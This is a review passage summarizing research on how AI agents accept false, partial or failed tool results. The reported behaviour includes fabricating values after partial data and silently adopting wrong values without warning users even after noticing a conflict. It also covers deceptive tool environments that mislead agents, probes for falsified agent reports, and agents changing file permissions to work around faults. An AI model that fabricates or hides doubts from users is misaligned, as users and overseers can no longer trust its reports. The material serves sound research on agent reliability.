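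The model also chooses what to compute and which output to read. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran simulations with a tool that writes a standard report, and they could also define their own output files. When given only an index to the report, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did not open the report in more than half of their runs. In most runs they read their own files instead. One agent truncated a number from its own file and gave that as its answer, although the index pointed to the section of the report with the expected value.

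A search tool that returns pages along with a model-written summary is both an observer and a generator. The runtime could split its output into two results, one for the quoted text and one for the summary. *TRACER* (2026) uses finer labels. Each sentence an agent writes must come with an exact passage from a tool result and a label such as quotation, compression or inference. Software can check that the passage appears in the tool result by comparing characters, but this doesn't show that a summary represents the passage fairly.

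Judge models are another mixed case. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that using one language model to evaluate another is "structurally unsound" unless the software separates the classes. Their definition of warrant supports a narrower conclusion, because under it any new observation strengthens a claim, whoever obtains it. A judge adds an observation when it queries the approval system itself or runs the tests on a piece of code. A judge that only rereads the transcript gets no new information about whether the results are true, but it can still check whether the agent reported them faithfully, for example by noticing that the agent skipped a row.

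### What remains of the theorem

Passing a statement through a tool call doesn't by itself make it more credible. If software accepts every tool result as an observation, and one of the tools is a language model, the software can give a guess the same status as a measurement. A better model's guesses are more accurate, but the software still can't distinguish them from measurements.

Romanchuk and Bondar limit the theorem to architectures that don't label tools by class, and they say that labelling generators and excluding their results from the observations prevents laundering. They also claim that improving the models can't help, which goes too far. Improving the models can't correct the label, but it can make the second model's answer better evidence. They hold that support for a claim depends on its connection to observations and never on the quality of whatever produced it, but reliabilists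 such as Goldman would disagree.

### Labels in a runtime

Romanchuk (2026) also proposes rules for such labels in *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that expired in July 2026. Each piece of evidence gets a status and a confidence between 0 and 1. Text written by a model must have the status "inferred", even if it arrives through a tool. A database record counts as observed or confirmed, with confidence 1.0. The software then uses these entries to set how firmly the agent may speak.

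With the risk expert as its only source, the agent could no longer output "Postpone Task X", only "If the supplier is unreliable, postpone Task X" or a statement that it can't determine what to do. An auditor would also see immediately that the decision was based on a model's opinion.

The draft explicitly doesn't check whether statements are true. An out-of-date database row still gets confidence 1.0, while an answer from a well-tested model counts as weak no matter how often the model has been right. A runtime could avoid the second problem by recording the model's measured accuracy along with its class. When the draft combines evidence on a factual matter, the strongest item also sets the strength for all the others, so one confirmed database record about Task X could allow the agent to assert a second model's factual guess about the same task.

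The runtime would have to record which inputs each result came from to close that gap and the similar one with the calculator. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, says they need to include each call's tool and its schema, the arguments, the result and the later steps that used it. The record would then show that the $12,400 depends on the guess of 40%.

When one model passes its findings to another, it also needs to pass on the labels. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised weak sourcing in 97 of 100 sets of pages. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to 3. Wrong labels were just as influential. In another test, a weak model labelled 41 poorly sourced claims as independently supported, and four answering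 models presented these claims as established in 159 of 164 cases. With correct labels, they did so in none of 236 cases.

Someone therefore has to make sure that the labels are right. The agent is badly placed to do this because it sees a tool's description but never its code. The tool's developer could declare the class, but the declaration becomes false if the developer later replaces a database lookup with a call to a model. Even a correct label wouldn't protect the refund agent from someone who can forge records in the approval system, because the false record would still come from an observer.

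## How often agents accept false or incomplete results

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) tested five language models with a broken calculator. The models often copied its wrong answers, so they were far less accurate than they were with no calculator.

Researchers have since run similar tests on agents with many kinds of tool. They deliberately corrupt or break tool results, a method called fault injection, and then compare the agent's final answer with the truth. The injected faults are of three types. Suppose again that an agent asks an orders service for a company's revenue.

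- **A plausible false value.** The service returns a figure that looks normal but is wrong.
- **A partial result that looks whole.** The service returns half of the rows, with no sign that there are others.
- **An open refusal or error.** The service replies that the agent lacks permission, or that the request timed out.

### Plausible false values

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from small open-weight ones such as Gemma 4 12B to commercial ones such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model used three tools in turn, and the researchers changed only the part of each tool result that mattered for the answer.

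- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a question set that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. Each question had a fixed wrong answer, which another model worked into the search results. For a question about the German chancellor, the results named Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office.
- **Sub-agent.** The models had to summarize scientific papers and novels, and could ask a second language model for a summary of each one. One main claim in each summary was false. The summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, for example, described the transformer as using convolution instead of attention.
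- **Code executor.** The models solved 300 arithmetic problems with a tool that runs programs. The tool multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor of up to two, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

The **adoption rate** is how often false content shown to the agent appears in its final answer. The **override rate** is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, here in at least two of three attempts.

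| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of the wrong numbers and GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4%. With web search, adoption of false answers ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. A model that did well with one tool could do badly with another. Muse Glimmer, for example, adopted 67.7% of the false search answers.

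The models adopted less believable errors less often. They adopted only 12.6% of false search answers that were correct answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. They adopted 36.9% of invented names and absurd numbers, perhaps because an invented name at least looks like an answer to a question about a person. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that had the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They adopted 57.1% of wrong logarithms but only 13.0% of wrong sums. So the models do screen tool results, but mostly for errors that are easy to spot.

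### When following the tool is a mistake

A high adoption rate doesn't by itself show that an agent did anything wrong, because people give agents tools to supply information the model lacks. If every search result names the same chancellor and the model's training ended a year ago, the agent can reasonably accept the name. Adoption was higher where the models likely had less information. It was 76.6% for facts that change quickly and 59.7% for facts that never change. With the sub-agent, it was 55.4% for papers published after the models' training ended and 24.0% for papers published before.

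The override rate comes closer to measuring mistakes, because the model could have answered correctly. Without a tool, for example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. Several of them switched to Albert II after seeing the corrupted search results, although no recent event could have changed the answer.

But even an override can be a sensible decision that turned out badly. Suppose a model is right on 90% of some kind of question, a search tool is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. The two can then disagree in three ways:

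- the model is right and the tool is wrong, with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045;
- the model is wrong and the tool is right, with probability 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095;
- both are wrong, with different answers, with probability of at most 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005.

The tool is right in about 0.095 / 0.145 ≈ 66% of disagreements, so an agent that can't tell when the tool is right should follow it. In a test where every result is false, the same agent would have an override rate of 100%. The override rate therefore measures how much damage a false result does once the agent receives it. Whether the agent trusts the tool too much also depends on how often the tool is wrong.

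Some overrides are hard to justify, however reliable the agent assumed the tool to be. Even when the false search answer was unrelated to the question, agents replaced a correct answer with it in 6.6% of cases. The code executor distorted every number it printed, so an agent could have detected the fault by asking for 2 + 2, but repeating the original calculation would have returned the same wrong number.

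In the search test, Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from the results, including from the web addresses, so agents couldn't find it by searching more. An agent could only rely on what it already knew or admit that it was unsure.

One comparison suggests that models accept a number more readily because it comes from a tool. Six of the models adopted wrong numbers 40.2% of the time when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the same numbers were in the user's message. Part of this gap is probably due to different instructions, since the models were told to use the executor in the first case and to solve the problem themselves in the second. For search results and document summaries, which the models couldn't easily recompute, it made little difference whether the text came from a tool or from the user.

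Results on harder tasks were mixed. On 60 multiple-choice questions about long documents, a false sentence in the sub-agent's report determined the answer in 94.7% of cases, and the override rate was 91.9%. This override rate is hard to interpret because the models averaged only 40.3% accuracy without the report on questions with four options, so many of their correct answers must have been guesses. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, the override rate was 21.4%, lower than in the main test.

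The errors also compound. In another set of tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. They solved about 98% to 99% of the tasks when both tools returned correct results, but between 20% and 26% when both tools were corrupted.

### Partial results that look whole

The agent that reported revenue of 32,000 from half of the rows was part of a larger experiment by Kaynar and colleagues. They built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks that each took two to seven tool calls. They broke one tool in each run, in one of nine ways, but always left another route to the answer. Four agents, running on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs.

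The researchers sorted the outcomes into three groups. A correct answer matched the truth, a fabrication stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and an honest failure gave no result.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
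| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exited with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Every agent fabricated more often with partial data than with any other fault. The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. For example, a result with only one row can't lose half of its rows.

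Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but their statistics support this only weakly. The fault type accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, which leaves most of it unexplained. Fabrication rates also differed considerably between models, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Partial data was a weakness even for DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated an answer in 27.2% of those runs.

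In the main experiment, different faults affected different tools and tasks. The researchers got better evidence from a further test, in which they broke the same tool at the same point and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a refusal. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 25% of runs after partial data and 0% after a refusal. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, were 37% and 33%, so it made up answers almost regardless of what it received.

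### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues argue that partial data leads to fabrication through **silent ingestion**, their term for when an agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on it. This is simpler than another possible explanation, in which the agent notices the problem, retries repeatedly, fills its context with confusing material and finally invents an answer.

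When faults persisted regardless of retries, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Agents that retried at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7%. This is evidence against the idea that repeated failure pushes agents to fabricate.

The comparison doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication, though. A truncated read never visibly fails, so every run with partial data automatically counted as low-retry and raised that group's fabrication rate. The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated the faulty call itself after partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs they repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. Repeating it probably wouldn't have helped much here, because the tool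 would have returned the same damaged result. The agent needed to get the data another way or count the rows.

Some partial results are more dangerous than others. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for a single exact value, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never supplied it. Most of their tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool result couldn't support, or if it refused for a made-up reason such as a privacy policy.

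When a result had the status "ok" but "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% when unreadable characters replaced the value, 18.6% when the data was outdated or expired, and only 3.5% when the result was truncated. Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap. Kaynar and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect of truncation, but they left half of an orders table, which an agent could still add up to a total. The danger seems to lie in results that still contain something that can pass for an answer.

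Such results can also do damage later. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools called ToolUniverse, points out that partial results remain available for further reasoning, whereas explicit errors do not. An agent that has accepted 32,000 as the revenue might use it in a growth forecast, and the forecast would not show that rows were missing.

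### Open refusals and errors

Agents are much better at reporting a failure when the tool returns an explicit error. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that were denied permission honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of runs. Under the main prompt in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers after a server error or a timeout.

The agents in the first experiment still fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs after being denied permission. The tasks may explain the difference. Sethi and colleagues asked for one value and offered no other way to get it, so the model could do little except report the failure. A task with several steps gives an agent more chances to go wrong after the refusal, for example by using a related figure from another file.

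"Honest failure" is also a generous label, since it includes runs in which the agent never produced an answer, perhaps because it ran out of steps. After a denied permission, agents usually didn't mislead the user, but they found the right answer in only 6.6% of runs, even though every task had another route to it.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems for trading, travel booking and similar jobs. The models treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the simulated systems produce some errors of their own. The wrong values therefore raised the rate by only about 32 percentage points.

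Agents that noticed an error didn't always recover from it. Kraishan compared the final state of each run with the state that the same model reached without a fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the models behave partly at random. The match rate fell to 39.9% when a tool had disappeared, but timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values made no clear difference.

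Some newer models also respond well to a missing tool. In a disaster-relief task from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions required the agent to check what resources were available before requesting any, but the tool for checking was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed this out and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. This is a single task, so it doesn't show how common such responses are.

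### When a tool is worse than no tool

These experiments show that bad results hurt, but not whether the agent would have done better with no results at all. To find out, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared three conditions, in which the agent's searches returned the right pages, misleading material or no evidence. The prompt, tools and step limit were the same in each. With no evidence, the agent had to rely on what the model already knew.

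Most of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The score is F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The researchers also used FEVER, where the agent judges whether a claim is true, and ran a small pilot with a calculator. Both of these are scored by the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | Correct results | No evidence | Misleading results | Break-even share |
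|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

In every row, misleading results left the agent worse off than no evidence. The last column, which follows from the other three, gives the point at which the tool stops being worth using. Let C, N and M be the scores with correct results, no evidence and misleading results. If a share q of questions gets misleading results and the rest get correct ones, the average score with the tool is (1 − q)C + qM. This is higher than N as long as

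q < (C − N) / (C − M).

For GPT-4o the limit is (65.8 − 52.7) / (65.8 − 2.8) ≈ 0.21, so the search tool can help on average even if it misleads the model on one question in five. For Llama 3.1 8B, which could answer almost no questions alone, the tool is worth using even if it misleads the model on nine in ten. A model that can answer more questions without a tool needs a more reliable one, because it gains less from good results and loses more when misled. The calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one. If it is worse, as it usually is in medicine or accounting, the limit is lower.

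The misleading results in the table lasted for the whole run. In another condition, only the first search returned misleading results, and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.1 in that condition, compared with 44.8 when all results were correct. One bad result seems to do limited harm if the agent keeps searching and good evidence is available.

An agent can also score low here without believing anything false. The misleading paragraphs in the main test were mostly irrelevant, because they came from pages the agent hadn't asked for. With these results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 steps. It was probably still searching for the right page when its steps ran out, although it could have answered many of the questions from memory. When the researchers instead used wrong pages on related topics, Qwen2.5 7B scored 9.5, still below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence.

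### Deceptive environments

A false result may also be part of a wider deception, in which someone controls much of what an agent can look up. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this by building POTEMKIN, a test system that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the results. They tested two kinds of deception in more than 11,000 runs.

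In the tests of false content, agents judged factual claims using ten retrieved passages. Excluding cases where an agent declined to give a verdict, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong when none of the passages were false. This rose to 40.2% with one false passage and about 58% with five. An attacker can therefore mislead an agent without controlling most of what it reads.

In the tests of false paths, agents followed references through a network of real scientific papers and invented ones that the researchers had added. The invented papers led only to each other, so an agent that followed them wasted its steps, even if it believed nothing false. On average, agents entered a false path in 59.1% of runs, and those that did spent about 55% of their lookups on invented papers.

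| Agent | Wrong verdicts, half the passages false | Entered a false path |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

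The first five agents took part in the main experiment, and the researchers added the other five later to see whether newer models behave differently. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents that resist one kind of deception better are often more vulnerable to the other. The example that looks clearest, Llama 3 70B, hardly used its tools. Only 8 of its 450 runs involved enough lookups to count as a test, and it entered a false path in 7 of those 8. The researchers advise treating an agent that makes so few lookups as untested.

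Without Llama, the table doesn't show a trade-off. Among the other four original agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 72B did worst on both. The results support a weaker claim, that doing well against false content doesn't guarantee doing well against false paths, or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest wrong verdicts of all ten agents but still entered a false path in 58.0% of runs. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict which deceptions of one kind would work, and it did barely better than chance on the other kind.

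Agents also rejected true claims, more often when the wording was cautious, such as "results suggest" (14.5%), than when it was confident, such as "results prove" (6.8%). The samples were very small, and the difference appears to be about ten rejections versus five. If the effect is real, a tool that reports its uncertainty could make an agent less likely to believe a correct result.

### From injected faults to ordinary use

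An injected fault shows what an agent does once a false result has arrived. How often users get wrong answers also depends on how often that happens. Suppose 1% of tool results are false, the agent adopts 40% of those, and a task takes 20 independent calls. The chance that the agent adopts at least one false result is then

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.40)²⁰ ≈ 0.08.

A tool can be useful most of the time even when the adoption rate is high, and a small error rate can still affect one in twelve long tasks.

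Ordinary errors may be less persuasive than injected ones. Yang and colleagues targeted the answer to each question, removing the correct answer and making the surrounding text agree with their changes. In an ordinary web search, a wrong page often appears next to a right one. *ToolGate* (2026) reports on naturally occurring errors in agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent had settled on the right answer before it saw a wrong tool output. It then changed to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%), far below the 56.4% override rate for corrupted searches. The 13.9% figure is rough because a model judged whether each output was correct, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the cases. Some of the wrong outputs may also have had little bearing on the question.

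Ordinary faults can also be worse than injected ones because they may last for weeks and affect every agent that uses the same service. It is hard to find out how common they are, since the silent failures they cause may never be counted if nobody reads the output closely. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a published account of a deployed system in which an agent mistook a stored error page for content and wrote a confident analysis of it. People reading that system's output were the first to catch 70% of its silent failures.

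### Newer models

Many of the models in these experiments are small or old, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones. Yang and colleagues tested four stronger models on 90 of their search questions.

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
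| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages of 68.0% and 56.4% for the 14 other models, but far from zero. They are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate. A question counted as one the model could answer if the model got it right once, possibly by luck. The rates also don't show a simple trend with capability, because Gemini 3.7 Flash had an override rate of 21.3% on the full set of questions.

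Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely than Grok 4.6 to give the false answer after seeing it, but it saw that answer on only 60% of the questions, while Grok 4.6 saw it on every one. Across all 90 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 therefore gave the false answer less often, on about 36% compared with about 49% for Grok 4.6.

The newer agents in the POTEMKIN experiment also resisted false content better than the older ones. When half of the passages were false, they gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, compared with about 58% for the original five. The newer agents still entered false paths in an average of 72.7% of runs.

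Stronger models will probably help most where a false result conflicts with something the model knows or can work out. A stronger model is more likely to remember who Laika was, or to see that a logarithm is too large. This advantage disappears when a partial result contains no clue to what is missing. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, for example, even recent models overlooked a second matching record until the tool revealed that it existed. Adding a row count to the orders service is likely to prevent more errors of this kind than replacing the model.

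## Noticing a wrong result and acting on the doubt

Adding a row count gives an agent a reason to doubt a partial result, but the doubt helps the user only if the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent has to calculate the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, one of the arithmetic problems Yang and colleagues used. The answer is about 7.05, but a faulty code executor returns 9.87. The agent could then do four things, some without the others.

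- **An internal signal.** The numbers inside the model, called activations, differ from those that a correct result would have produced.
- **Stated doubt.** The agent's reasoning mentions that 9.87 looks too high, perhaps because 2.5⁷ is already about 610.
- **A corrected answer.** The agent answers 7.05.
- **A warning.** The agent tells the user that the tool returned a questionable number.

### Doubt without a correction

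Yang and colleagues collected runs in which an agent's final answer contained the false value. They used another model to check whether the reasoning just before that answer mentioned a conflict or the correct value, and whether the answer included a warning to the user.

| Tool and model | Runs | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the correct value | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code executor, Qwen3 30B Thinking | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
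| Code executor, Qwen3 235B Thinking | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Code executor, GPT-5.4 nano | 499 | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Web search, Qwen3 30B Thinking | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Web search, Qwen3 235B Thinking | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Web search, GPT-5.4 nano | 445 | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

With the code executor, the two Qwen models usually had the right number in their reasoning but gave the wrong one as their answer. The prompt's instruction to solve the problem with the tool may be partly responsible, because a model could interpret it as a request for the tool's number, even if that number looks wrong.

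These percentages cover only runs that ended in a false answer, so they don't show how often doubt fails. Qwen3 235B Thinking adopted 19.2% of the plausible wrong numbers, and doubt may have kept it from adopting many of the others. The judge also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts. Three people checked a sample of the search runs and, by majority, rejected about 16% of the conflicts the judge had marked. The GPT figures are hard to compare with the others because OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning.

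Warnings were rare for almost every model. Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of answers that adopted false content warned the user, and 67% of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%. Muse Glimmer warned in 53.3% of its false search answers but in none of the 37 code-executor answers that the judge could assess. *AgentAbstain* treats conflicting evidence as a reason to consult the user. For example, if the user mentions a 2 pm meeting and the calendar lists it at 3 pm, the agent shouldn't silently choose one.

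### What a probe detects

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It computes a score w·h + b from a list of activations h, with the weights w and the constant b fitted so that the score separates two groups of examples.

Yang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish correct from corrupted numbers in the code executor's first result. The probes used the model's activations from just after that result, before the model had written anything in response. In every example, the agent went on to accept the number. The probes' AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.997 for Qwen3 30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B.

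A linear probe only measures how well some information can be decoded from activations with a weighted sum, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. It doesn't show what the information is about or whether the model uses it, so the probe evidence doesn't establish that the models knew the results were false and passed them on anyway.

The information may have been quite superficial. The sum of two numbers with three decimal places has at most three, but multiplying that sum by an arbitrary factor usually gives more, so a probe could detect many corrupted sums from the number of decimal places. Agents also adopted wrong logarithms far more often than wrong sums, so the two groups contained different mixtures of problems. A probe that only detected logarithms would do somewhat better than chance.

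Probes for truth and lying have similar problems. In a control test in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could distinguish models given different instructions even when the responses stated no value and so contained no lie to detect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

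A model may also contain information that has little effect on its output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a network a probe depended on and which the model's output depended on. Disabling parts that mattered only to the output changed it every time, while disabling parts that mattered only to the probe destroyed the probe's score but barely changed the output.

A probe can also use activations from a model other than the one that acted. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed records of Gemini agents under pressure into a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. A probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. The probe had no access to Gemini's activations, so it must have relied on something in the records.

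A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. At a 2% false positive rate, the same probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. If a probe for false tool results matched the rates at the 2% setting, and 100 of 10,000 results were false, it would flag about 57 false results and 198 true ones, so only 22% of its alarms would be correct.

Probes may also fail in conditions unlike their training. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes to detect an agent's own wrong tool calls during normal operation. On Qwen2.5 14B, the probes' AUROC was 0.695 in normal operation but 0.431, worse than guessing, under one type of attack. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty while it wrote the call still scored 0.758. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) is more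 encouraging, because its probes for wrong calls also worked on types of error absent from their training. It is unclear whether a probe trained on distorted arithmetic would recognize an outdated database record.

No probe can detect missing rows that leave no trace in the transcript, because the model computes its activations from the transcript.

### Noticing and recovering

In 1,920 trials, Kraishan found that agents noticed error messages far more often than plausible wrong values. Agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed a fault (55.6% of trials) or not (55.7%).

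This comparison is misleading because it mixes different faults. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool, which was also the hardest fault to recover from. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also accounted for which model was running, this ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant. Recovery depended only on the final state of the simulated system, so an agent that read a wrong share price and repeated it to the user could still count as having recovered.

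Agents can also recover without mentioning a problem. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026) took successful runs on HotpotQA questions, altered one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with working tools. Over 3,175 runs with three models, 87.5% of the runs that were judged still reached the correct answer, but 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Recovery rates were 94% to 98% for GPT-4.1 and 71% to 78% for Llama 3.3 70B. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or irrelevant, but usually missed wrong facts in fluent text.

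These conditions favoured the agents, since there was only one bad result and each model had already answered the question correctly once. Some agents may have found the right page in a later search without comparing it with the false one. The user still gets a correct answer in that case, but nobody learns that the tool is faulty, so it may mislead the next agent.

An agent that notices a fault also needs a way to act on it. When denied permission, the agents tested by Kaynar and colleagues usually reported the failure but rarely found the answer. When the researchers let them change the permissions on the blocked files, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers on the same 24 tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while those of Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 0% to 4.2%. However, an operator may not want an agent to change permissions, because somebody may have restricted the file on purpose.

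Larger models are better at working around faults, but *When Tools Fail* found that this ability improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than the ability to complete ordinary tasks.

### Rejecting correct results

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a correct tool result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models that solve mathematics problems with a code executor. In one example, the tool correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning. Cases where a model ignored a correct tool result made up at least 15% of the errors for every model and problem set they analysed.

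Their remedy measures the model's confidence in the code it wrote. For a piece of code with n tokens (words or fragments of words), let pᵢ be the highest probability the model gave to any candidate for token i. The confidence is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A few uncertain tokens can lower C noticeably. For example, token probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 give a C of about 0.83. If C is above a threshold, the runtime prompts the model to trust the result and answer. Otherwise, it prompts the model to use the result to reconsider its reasoning. This method raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points for the eight models in the main test.

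The method works when the executor is sound and the main risk is bad code. It would probably do harm with a faulty executor, because a model can write correct code for the logarithm with high confidence, and the runtime would then prompt it to accept the wrong result, 9.87.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes the general task as deciding which information should change a belief, which should leave it unchanged and which to ignore. A remedy that makes agents reject more false results must therefore also be tested on true ones.

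### Prompts that ask for checks

Yang and colleagues tested three additional instructions on six models. "Compare" told the model to compare the tool result with its prior knowledge. "Verify" told it to make one different check if the two conflicted. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting evidence to the user and explain its choice. The table shows accuracy when tool results were correct and adoption when they were false.

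| Tool and measure | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

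The compare prompt lowered adoption the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also lowered accuracy when those tools were right. The adoption rates for web search cover slightly different questions under each prompt. On matching questions, the compare prompt lowered adoption by 5.3 points and accuracy by 3.3 points. Suppose a share q of search results is false, and that adopting a false answer costs as much as losing a correct one. The prompt is then worth using only if

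5.3q > 3.3(1 − q), or q > 0.38.

Few search tools are wrong that often. But almost all of the lost accuracy came from Qwen3 30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with false results, it received the false answer on only about half the questions, compared with 90% under the original prompt, so it had probably stopped searching in many cases. The compare prompt may be a better choice for other models.

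The verify prompt barely reduced accuracy, though extra checks take time. The prompt might lower adoption further in ordinary use, because in the search test even a well-chosen second query could not find the correct answer. The effect of the disclose prompt is harder to judge from this table, because an answer that gives the false value with a clear warning still counts as adoption.

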